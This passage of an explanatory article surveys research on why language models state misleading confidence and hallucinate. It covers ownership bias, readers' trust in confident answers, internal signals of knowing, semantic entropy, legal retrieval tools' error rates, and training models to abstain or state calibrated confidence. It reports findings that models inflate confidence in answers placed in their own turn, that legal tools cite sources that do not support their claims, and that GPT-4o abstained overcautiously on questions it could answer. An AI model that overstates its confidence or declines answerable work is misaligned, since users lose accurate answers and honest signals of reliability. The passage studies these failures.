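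Another source of overconfidence in chat assistants is that they rate an answer as more likely to be right when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. On MMLU, stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. When models used a scale of words from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points, respectively.

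Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model gives high confidence to whatever it appears to have generated, as if it would otherwise have generated something else. But the models had not chosen most of these answers, since the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time. Confidence in the four options, which can't all be right, totalled between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. Another possible explanation is that the training data contains few conversations in which an assistant gives an answer and then rates it as unlikely. In either case, moving the answer to the user's turn before asking about it is an easy way to get a more realistic figure, although the total was still between 135% and 243%.

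### How readers take confident answers

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its text. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each person 40 questions, each with a model's answer. The questions came from MMLU or a trivia collection, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's own probability.

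In the first experiment the models explained their answers in their usual style. For the multiple-choice questions, participants thought the models were considerably more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Chance that a right answer gets the higher confidence: model's probability | The same for readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
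| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The models had computed a fairly useful signal of which answers to doubt, but readers received very little of it.

The finding that people overestimate accuracy may partly reflect the choice of questions. To cover all levels of difficulty, the researchers included many questions on which the models' probabilities were low, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. People used to better results from chatbots may therefore have expected too much. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

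In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were least confident when an explanation began "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure", so they noticed the hedges. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones (medians of 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5), but were no better at spotting errors in them. Assistants that give full, well-organized answers may therefore gain trust unrelated to their accuracy.

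Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording follows its computed probability by keeping only the cases from the second experiment in which the two matched. In these cases, a low probability was paired with "I am not sure", a medium one with "I am somewhat sure" and a high one with "I am sure". Readers' estimates were then closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This remedy works only if the computed probability is informative, and post-training can make it less so.

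The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, even when the wording matched the probability. Most had no expert knowledge of the subjects, and they had only the model's text and their own memory to rely on. When they rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Hedged wording could help them recognize a doubtful answer, but they would have needed another source to find a better one.

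## Whether a model can tell that it is guessing

Wording that matches a model's confidence helps readers only if the model is more confident in facts it has learned than in its guesses. A model's internal activity may differ between making up a birthday for Mia Holdner and naming Paris as the capital of France, and researchers have found several differences of this kind. But a pattern that accompanies wrong answers may not affect what the model writes, and a signal that does affect the answer may not reliably indicate whether that answer is true.

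### Asking a model to judge its own answers

The simplest way to test whether a model can tell that it is guessing is to ask it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed Anthropic's models their own answers, asked whether each was true, and used the probability the models gave to "True" as a measure of confidence. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the measure distinguished right from wrong answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions. It worked better when the prompt also listed other answers the model had given to the same question, probably because a model tends to rate its own answer as plausible when that answer is shown alone.

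They also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly. Models trained on trivia could partly predict their success on arithmetic, code and story completion, but their estimates were badly calibrated on those tasks. Adding a document relevant to the question appropriately raised the estimate.

A model trained to predict whether it will answer correctly might only learn which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small, so much of the prediction may rest on general difficulty. Predicting difficulty is still useful for deciding when to abstain, but it is not the same as detecting a gap in the model's own knowledge.

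### Whether confidence affects the decision to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as four-option multiple choice. In the first round the models had to answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions. In the second round the models could also abstain.

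A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text did. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. A ten-point increase in confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely.

However, GPT-4o did not choose its abstentions very well. It abstained on 566 questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. If the 300 questions it answered correctly when it could abstain were also ones it got right when it had to answer, then it had correctly answered about 337 (60%) of the 566 questions it later skipped. Some of this caution probably came from the prompt, which included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option.

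To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference in activity between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered other questions, a technique called steering. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. At the strongest settings, it abstained on 7.0% when they added the difference and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

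This is good evidence that the model uses the signal, but the signal may reflect more than confidence in the answer. The researchers picked the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. A difference computed from those questions partly captures the tendency to abstain, so we should expect it to change how often the model abstains.

Unlike the small models that Moon tested, GPT-4o also responded when the researchers told it how confident it had to be to answer. But it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even though the stated threshold was only 46%. Gemma barely responded to the same instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that worked best.

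None of this requires the model to contain hidden information about which answers are right. The AUROC of a signal is the chance that it gives a right answer a higher value than a wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random signal and 1 for a perfect one. Gemma's internal activity just before the answer had an AUROC of 0.59, no better than the 0.62 for the probabilities of the options.

Stated confidence is even less closely tied to correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide separately whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In the four models that did not reason in writing, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options,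 the difference was only 0.02. After Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that those probabilities could explain, the remainder still predicted the decision but was almost unrelated to correctness.

The rating and the decision should agree to some extent, because both come from showing the model its answer and asking for a verdict. But the result means that a user may learn more from "90% sure" about whether the model will stand by an answer than about whether the answer is right. Still, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

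### Familiar names and missing facts

Researchers can study where such a signal comes from by asking a model about people. The model combines the tokens of a name into a single representation at the last token. Components called attention heads then copy facts about the person from there to the place where the answer begins. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that the same representation records whether the name is familiar.

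*Do I Know This Entity? Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* tested Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The study examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four categories, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, *12 Angry Men* activates the first, and the nonexistent "20 Angry Men" activates the second.

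The researchers found these features in the base model, so text prediction alone can produce them. This makes sense, because a good predictor has to treat Mia Holdner's birthday differently from a celebrity's.

Post-training seems to reuse the same features to control when a model declines to answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smallest assistant model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing the feature made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player. The unknown-name feature also made later attention heads attend less to the name, which made it harder for them to retrieve facts. These effects were weaker in larger models.

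Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. Features for being unable to answer are active by default and push the model toward declining.
2. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities. These suppress the default, and the model answers.
3. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, leaves the default in place, and the model declines.
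4. If the name is familiar but the fact is missing, the known-entity features may still suppress the default. The model then produces a plausible answer.

Artificially activating the "known answer" features made the model say quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write.

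This mechanism tracks familiarity with the name, which is only a rough substitute for knowing the fact. An assistant may therefore decline to give Mia Holdner's birthday but invent one for a local politician whose name appears in hundreds of news stories. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so other parts of the model may also affect whether it answers.

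Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of error among questions that an assistant model did answer. One feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It also activates on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. So the model contains some information about likely errors even when it answers.

### The circuit that decides between answering and abstaining

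In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They studied ten post-trained open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a mix of answerable questions and three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

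Each model's tendency to answer was measured before it wrote anything. The measure was a margin: the highest score of any token that could begin an answer, minus the highest score of any token that begins a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive margin indicates a tendency to answer. The sign of the margin matched whether the full response gave an answer in 97.6% of cases. The margin was positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

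To find the components responsible, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each attention head and each feed-forward block, the other main component of a layer. They tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then, in separate runs, they added pressure to open every gate and pressure to close every gate. The components whose gates resisted this pressure formed the circuit, a median of 5.2% of the model's components. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstaining in later ones.

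The researchers then amplified each group to as much as three times its normal strength:

| Change to the circuit | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answering components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstaining components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

The two error rates add up to between 61% and 63% in every row. Amplification therefore makes the models more or less likely to answer, but no better at identifying which questions have answers. Amplifying the answering components to ten times their normal strength or more almost eliminated wrongly declined questions. Amplifying the abstaining components, even to a thousand times their normal strength, did not stop the models from answering some questions that have no answer.

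Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a push toward answering builds up early and is often corrected too late and too weakly. Another of their experiments complicates this account, because removing the answering components also made the models answer more often. It switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also reduced the AUROC of the margin by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components. The "answering" components thus seem to carry much of the information about which questions can be answered.

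The models do not make full use of this information. A small classifier trained on the circuit's activity correctly decided whether to answer 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own margins. It wrongly declined 12.7% of answerable questions, compared with 32.0% for the margins. The same kind of classifier trained on random components reached only about 69% accuracy, so the extra training alone does not explain the gain. On two new sets of questions, the average gain fell to 6.9 points, but the classifier still did better than the margin in all 24 comparisons.

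However, the study covers only unanswerable questions, which a reader can often recognize from the wording or the passage. For example, a reader can tell without searching their memory that a question about the distant future has no known answer. The study did not test wrong answers to questions that have an answer the model hasn't learned, such as Mia Holdner's birthday.

### Comparing several answers

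Semantic entropy needs no access to the inside of the model. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer the same question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model or a smaller program can judge. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is

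H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers in each group. Here is the result for three ways that ten answers might divide:

| Answers in each group | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| 6 / 4 | −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) | 0.67 |
| 2 / 2 / 2 / 2 / 2 | −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 | 1.61 |

High entropy means the answer depends heavily on chance. If a model picks Mia Holdner's birthday at random from the whole year, ten answers will all be different 88% of the time, which gives an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The measure doesn't show which answer is right. In the 6/4 case, the correct answer could be in the larger group, the smaller group or neither.

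Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, and a version of the true-or-false method from Kadavath and colleagues scored 0.70.

The uncertainty estimate depends heavily on how the program groups the answers. In one case, the program separated answers that gave only the year 1998 from answers that gave the full date, so it reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the groups can also depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. They propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

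A more basic limit is that the method detects only disagreement among a model's answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, such as that red enrages bulls, the entropy is 0, just as it is for ten correct answers about the capital of France. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. Their example is a model that sometimes gives the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar wrong one. Kim and colleagues would probably call that error a semantic illusion, since they reserve "confabulation" for errors that no rewording corrects.

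Semantic entropy would also miss guesses that come out the same each time. These include guesses made at a temperature near zero and many of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues found in a post-trained Llama model.

In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, semantic entropy was hardly better than chance at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. This is partly because it was designed for a different task. Ten replies of "I don't know" all mean the same thing, so a model that correctly declines every time has an entropy of 0, just like a model that gives the same answer every time.

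### Reading errors from internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Researchers record this activity on questions with known answers and train the probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. Unlike semantic entropy, a probe needs only one pass through the model, and it can in principle detect errors that the model repeats every time.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, built an especially simple detector of wrong answers from 50 multiple-choice questions. They fed each question to the model with the right answer and then with each wrong one, recorded the activity about two thirds of the way through the layers, and averaged the difference between right and wrong. A new answer scores high if its activity lies in the direction of that average difference. The method detected wrong answers with an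 AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the probability that the model gave to the answer.

The probe did much worse outside the type of question it was built on. A direction computed from school science questions also worked on factual questions from other subjects, but not on TruthfulQA. In two of the three small models examined, the directions for the different tests were almost at right angles, so a high score on one is weak evidence of a high score on another. A probe that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison had a similar weakness. Its average AUROC was 0.69, and it did worse when trained on questions from other datasets.

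This is probably because a probe can learn any feature that accompanies errors in its training examples, such as an obscure subject or an unusual phrasing. These features may not indicate errors elsewhere. The probe by Armstrong and colleagues also scores answers that the test supplies, and recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that its authors have become more skeptical.

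A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Steering experiments show that models do use some internal signals, but the ones identified so far are familiarity with a name and readiness to answer, and both can be present when the answer is wrong. There is therefore good evidence that models contain information about their likely errors and that related signals affect whether they answer, but much weaker evidence that they have a general sense of what they know that works across subjects and reliably stops them from guessing.

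Probes may still help with popular misconceptions, which semantic entropy can't detect. Given 50 TruthfulQA questions as examples, the method of Armstrong and colleagues picked the right option for 72% to 81% of the other questions, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the most probable option. Some of that gain may come from differences in how the test's writers worded true and false options. The method also needs examples labeled as false, so someone must already know that the popular belief is wrong.

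## Grounding answers in sources and training models to abstain

A model that has never seen Mia Holdner's birthday can avoid inventing one by looking the date up or by declining to answer. Developers have built both abilities into assistants. They also train models to give a realistic percentage chance that an answer is correct, so the reader can decide whether to use it. These remedies address different causes of error, and all have drawbacks.

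### Looking the answer up

Retrieval helps with facts that the model never learned or learned badly. Developers often call it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and it has three steps:

1. A search program compares the question with a collection of documents and selects a few passages. Some programs match words, while others compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
2. The system puts these passages in the prompt with the question.
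3. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

Grounding an answer in a source makes use of text prediction. After the words "Mia Holdner was born on" alone, the best prediction spreads probability across every day of the year. If the prompt also contains her entry in a birth register, one date becomes far more likely, because text that follows a document usually agrees with it. Newer models still need this help. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-5.1 invented legal citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

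Legal publishers were early to sell retrieval as a cure for hallucination, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools in spring 2024 with 202 preregistered questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims. The last column below is calculated from the others.

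| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI matched the hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI mainly by leaving questions unanswered, since it searched only articles by the publisher's own lawyers. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for errors. The tools tested are now old. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates don't estimate how often a lawyer would have met an error at the time.

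### How retrieval fails

Sometimes the search finds the wrong passage. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, a similar phrase with an unrelated meaning. Law is hard to search because an overruled decision can match a question as closely as a valid one.

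The model can also misread a relevant passage. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.

Other answers cite a real source that doesn't support the claim. When asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the narrow sense that the case exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source must also support the particular claim for the right court, place and date. These errors take longer to find than invented cases, because a search confirms that the case exists and a reader has to read it to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

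Magesh and colleagues estimated how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. An answer could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning about the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |

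On these figures, better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool mainly needed a model that read more accurately. These are informed guesses, because the researchers could see which documents the search returned but not which passages the model received.

The researchers also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software removed citations to cases marked as overruled but left the sentences in place. If so, the statements most likely to be false were also the hardest to check, because they had no citations.

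### Measurements from 2026

beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying the 2024 results to current products. It also reports that a US appeals court found errors in April 2026 in a brief whose author had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. One brief shows that errors still happen, but not how often.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, do give a rate, though for a different task. The team, which shares a senior author with the 2024 study, asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in US states, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments. Lexis+ AI got 64% right and Westlaw AI 58%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

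Westlaw AI found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. For example, it mistook laws about deducting child support for laws about food stamps. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws, but 69% of its "yes" answers were right. When the researchers asked it about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed.

The researchers' own tool, STARA, got 83% right, or 92% after they corrected the answer key. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor had compiled the key over six months. Of the 181 "yes" answers from STARA that counted as wrong under the original key, 135 pointed to real laws that the attorneys had missed.

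The 92% isn't comparable with the commercial scores, because the researchers corrected the answer key only for STARA. Correcting it for the commercial tools too would probably not close the gap, since in a sample of three question types the key was wrong for just 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false "yes" answers and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8. Westlaw AI also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context. STARA is slower than the commercial tools are supposed to be. It needs about 3.3 hours to answer one question for all fifty states, which they are supposed to do in minutes.

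*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models. The 317 questions covered the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the system and the law, between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support.

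This rate depends heavily on the length of the answer. GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but 20% of its answers contained at least one. That is close to the 24% expected if each of 18 claims independently had a 1.5% chance of being unsupported.

No search method was best for every model. On the civil code, replacing keyword search with a method that compares meaning cut the share of faulty answers from 41% to 14% for the open model Mixtral but raised it from 8% to 22% for GPT-5. The exact percentages are uncertain because the figures Das and colleagues report are inconsistent. For several systems, their stricter rate, which counts only claims the evidence contradicts, is higher than the rate for all unsupported claims, which is impossible by their definition.

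Error rates like these are easier to judge when compared with people's. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a test in which legal and general AI tools were at least as accurate as lawyers on legal research. The Department of Labor's attorneys also missed laws that a program found.

### Teaching a model to decline

If no source contains the date, the system should decline to give one. Developers can train this behavior with example questions whose answer is "I don't know", but which questions should get that answer depends on the model. A model trained to decline questions that people find hard may refuse some that it could answer. Developers can instead ask the model each question many times and check its answers. They keep the correct answer in the training example if nearly all of the model's answers are right, and replace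 it with "I don't know" if nearly all are wrong.

Models answer many questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. For a related purpose, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected 50 answers from a model to each of a large set of math problems. About 61% of the answers came from problems the model got right every time or wrong every time, and the other 39% came from problems with mixed results. For those mixed problems, a developer training the model to abstain would have to choose a cutoff. If a model answers a question correctly in 15 of 50 attempts, teaching it to decline that question prevents 35 errors but loses 15 right answers.

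Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, measured the effects of instructing a model, instead of training it, to abstain when evidence was insufficient. Of 50 questions, 10 came with a document that contained the answer, 10 came with two sources that contradicted each other, and 30 had no answer in the supplied material. Without the instruction, GPT-4o answered questions it should have declined, and these made up 30% of all the questions. The instruction reduced this to zero, but the model then also declined one of the ten answerable questions.

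Hintsanen also tried a gate, a program outside the model that blocks poorly supported answers. The gate averages three scores between 0 and 1: how well three answers to the question agree, how stable the answer is when the question is rephrased, and what share of its words appear in the documents. It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45. The gate blocked none of the answerable questions, but it let GPT-4o answer 7 of the 10 questions with contradictory sources, because the model had picked one source and repeated its claim consistently. Even the lowest scores that Hintsanen gives for these cases, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, average 0.46, just above the limit.

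Ten questions of each kind are too few to estimate rates precisely, and the models are old. But the larger experiment by Kumaran and colleagues also suggests that models give fewer right answers when they are more cautious.

A system can also search for the answer when it is uncertain. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker while it was still reasoning. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 57%. A small classifier then used the model's internal activity to determine whether to start a search.

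On the questions used for development, the system flagged 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 128 of 848 (15%) before training. About 83% of the flagged answers were wrong, so it also flagged roughly 116 right ones. Searching unnecessarily in those cases only wastes time, but declining to answer would have lost the right answers. The 88% is probably optimistic, because across six sets of questions the system flagged only 59% of wrong answers, up from 38%. Accuracy on these sets rose from 18% to 29%. Much of this gain may come from formatting, since the model ended only 59% of its responses with a proper answer line before training and nearly all of them afterwards.

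### Rewarding accurate confidence

Declining hides a guess that might have been useful. A stated percentage keeps the guess and warns the reader, but a right-or-wrong reward gives the model no reason to state a realistic one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract a penalty, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

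The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here are the rewards for an answer with a 30% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Average without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 | 0.30 |

For any chance p of being right and any stated confidence q, the average reward works out to

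p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p, so stating the true chance earns the most. That leaves p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic loss from text prediction lacks this second property. If it were the penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% would score 0.30 − 0.61, or −0.31, on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, would score 0. Training would therefore favor useless answers over reasonable guesses. The squared penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1, the value of a right answer.

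Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to guess. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
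| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training and lowered accuracy by about one point. On other questions the error was still 0.21, the size of the gap between stating 77% confidence and being right 56% of the time. Responses also grew from 92 to 249 tokens because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Leaving out the analysis shortened them to 113 tokens but raised the error on the training kind of question to 0.09. When the model trained with the ordinary reward was asked for such an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement comes from the reward.

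Guo and colleagues used the same reward, written with the square expanded, on factual questions. The calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. Among wrong answers, the share with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 34.5% to 35.8%.

### Separating reasoning from confidence

The penalty may reduce accuracy more on hard math problems. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with both kinds of reward. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition, the version trained with the penalty got 32.8% right, compared with 40.0% for the ordinary version. Over five tests the difference was much smaller, 56.5% to 57.4%, when both versions had to state their confidence. The ordinary version got 60.4% when it didn't have to, so asking for a percentage may itself cause some of the loss in accuracy.

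Damani and colleagues' proof that accuracy doesn't suffer is compatible with a drop in accuracy like this, because the proof describes the best possible policy, not how training approaches it. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model's parameters in opposing directions. They therefore apply the right-or-wrong reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and a separate confidence reward only to the tokens of the percentage. They compare the percentage with a mixture of the answer's own outcome and the success rate over eight attempts, which is a steadier target than a single outcome.

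This version got 60.8% right across the five tests, with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for the combined reward. Removing only the separation lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised the error to 0.258.

Wang and colleagues address an earlier obstacle, which is that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence percentages that the model outputs. They found three models that gave percentages below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. If a model almost always outputs 95%, training can rarely reward it for outputting 30%.

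They therefore add a round of imitation before reinforcement learning, to teach the model to use the whole range of percentages. The target for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. For a question that the model gets right in 15 of 50 attempts, right answers get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%, which average 30% over all the attempts. The training set has the same number of examples for each target. The model learns only the percentage from wrong answers, so that it doesn't imitate their faulty reasoning.

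Here is how this extra round changed the calibration error of Qwen3-8B under both kinds of confidence reward:

| Confidence reward | Math tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Combined (Damani and colleagues) | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 |
| Separate (Ma and colleagues) | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.324 → 0.173 |

Across the five reward methods that Wang and colleagues tried, accuracy also rose slightly, by 1.2 points on math and 1.5 points elsewhere. Their results give less reason to separate the rewards. Without the extra round, accuracy on math was 65.3% with the combined reward, 64.7% with separate rewards and 64.2% with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The loss of accuracy that Ma and colleagues found may therefore depend on training details.

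### The errors that remain

Some errors remain because preventing them would cost too many right answers. Imagine 100 questions and a perfectly calibrated model that states a confidence of 95% on 40 of them, 75% on 20, 50% on 20 and 10% on the last 20. The results depend on the confidence it needs before it answers:

| Answer only above | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 | 35 | 0 |
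| 25% | 63 | 17 | 20 |
| 60% | 53 | 7 | 40 |
| 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 25% prevents 18 errors and loses only 2 right answers. Raising it from 60% to 90% prevents 5 more errors and loses 15 right answers. An open rubric can specify which row the model should aim for. Getting more right answers without more errors requires giving the model more knowledge, through retrieval or training, or making it better at recognizing its wrong answers.

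Other questions have no right answer because their premise is false. One of Das and colleagues' examples asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't. An outside legal expert wrote new questions for their study, including 26 about the GDPR with false premises like this one. Between 12% and 54% of the answers to these 26 contained unsupported claims, and all six systems tested did worse on them than on the expert's other GDPR questions, though sometimes only slightly. Magesh and colleagues had found the 2024 tools fairly good at such questions, but they also counted a refusal as acceptable if it mentioned finding no relevant sources. A confidence reward doesn't solve this problem by itself. Unless the answer key accepts "the question is mistaken" as correct, the model can do no better than give a wrong answer with a stated confidence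 of 0%.

False sources are an even harder problem. If the retrieved pages all repeat the myth that red enrages bulls, the model will cite them accurately, and a consistency check won't detect the error. Training can't correct it either if the answer key contains the same error. Even expert keys have gaps. The Department of Labor's compilation, for example, was missing 135 laws, and a confidence reward based on it would have taught a model to doubt correct answers about those laws.

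## How a text predictor copies and amplifies bias

Letting a model look up facts or abstain does little to stop it from making nearly every engineer a man, because a story in which the engineer is "he" contains no false claim to correct. The training text may differ from the world, the model copies that text, and the way developers train and run the model can strengthen the copied pattern.

### Two senses of bias and two kinds of harm

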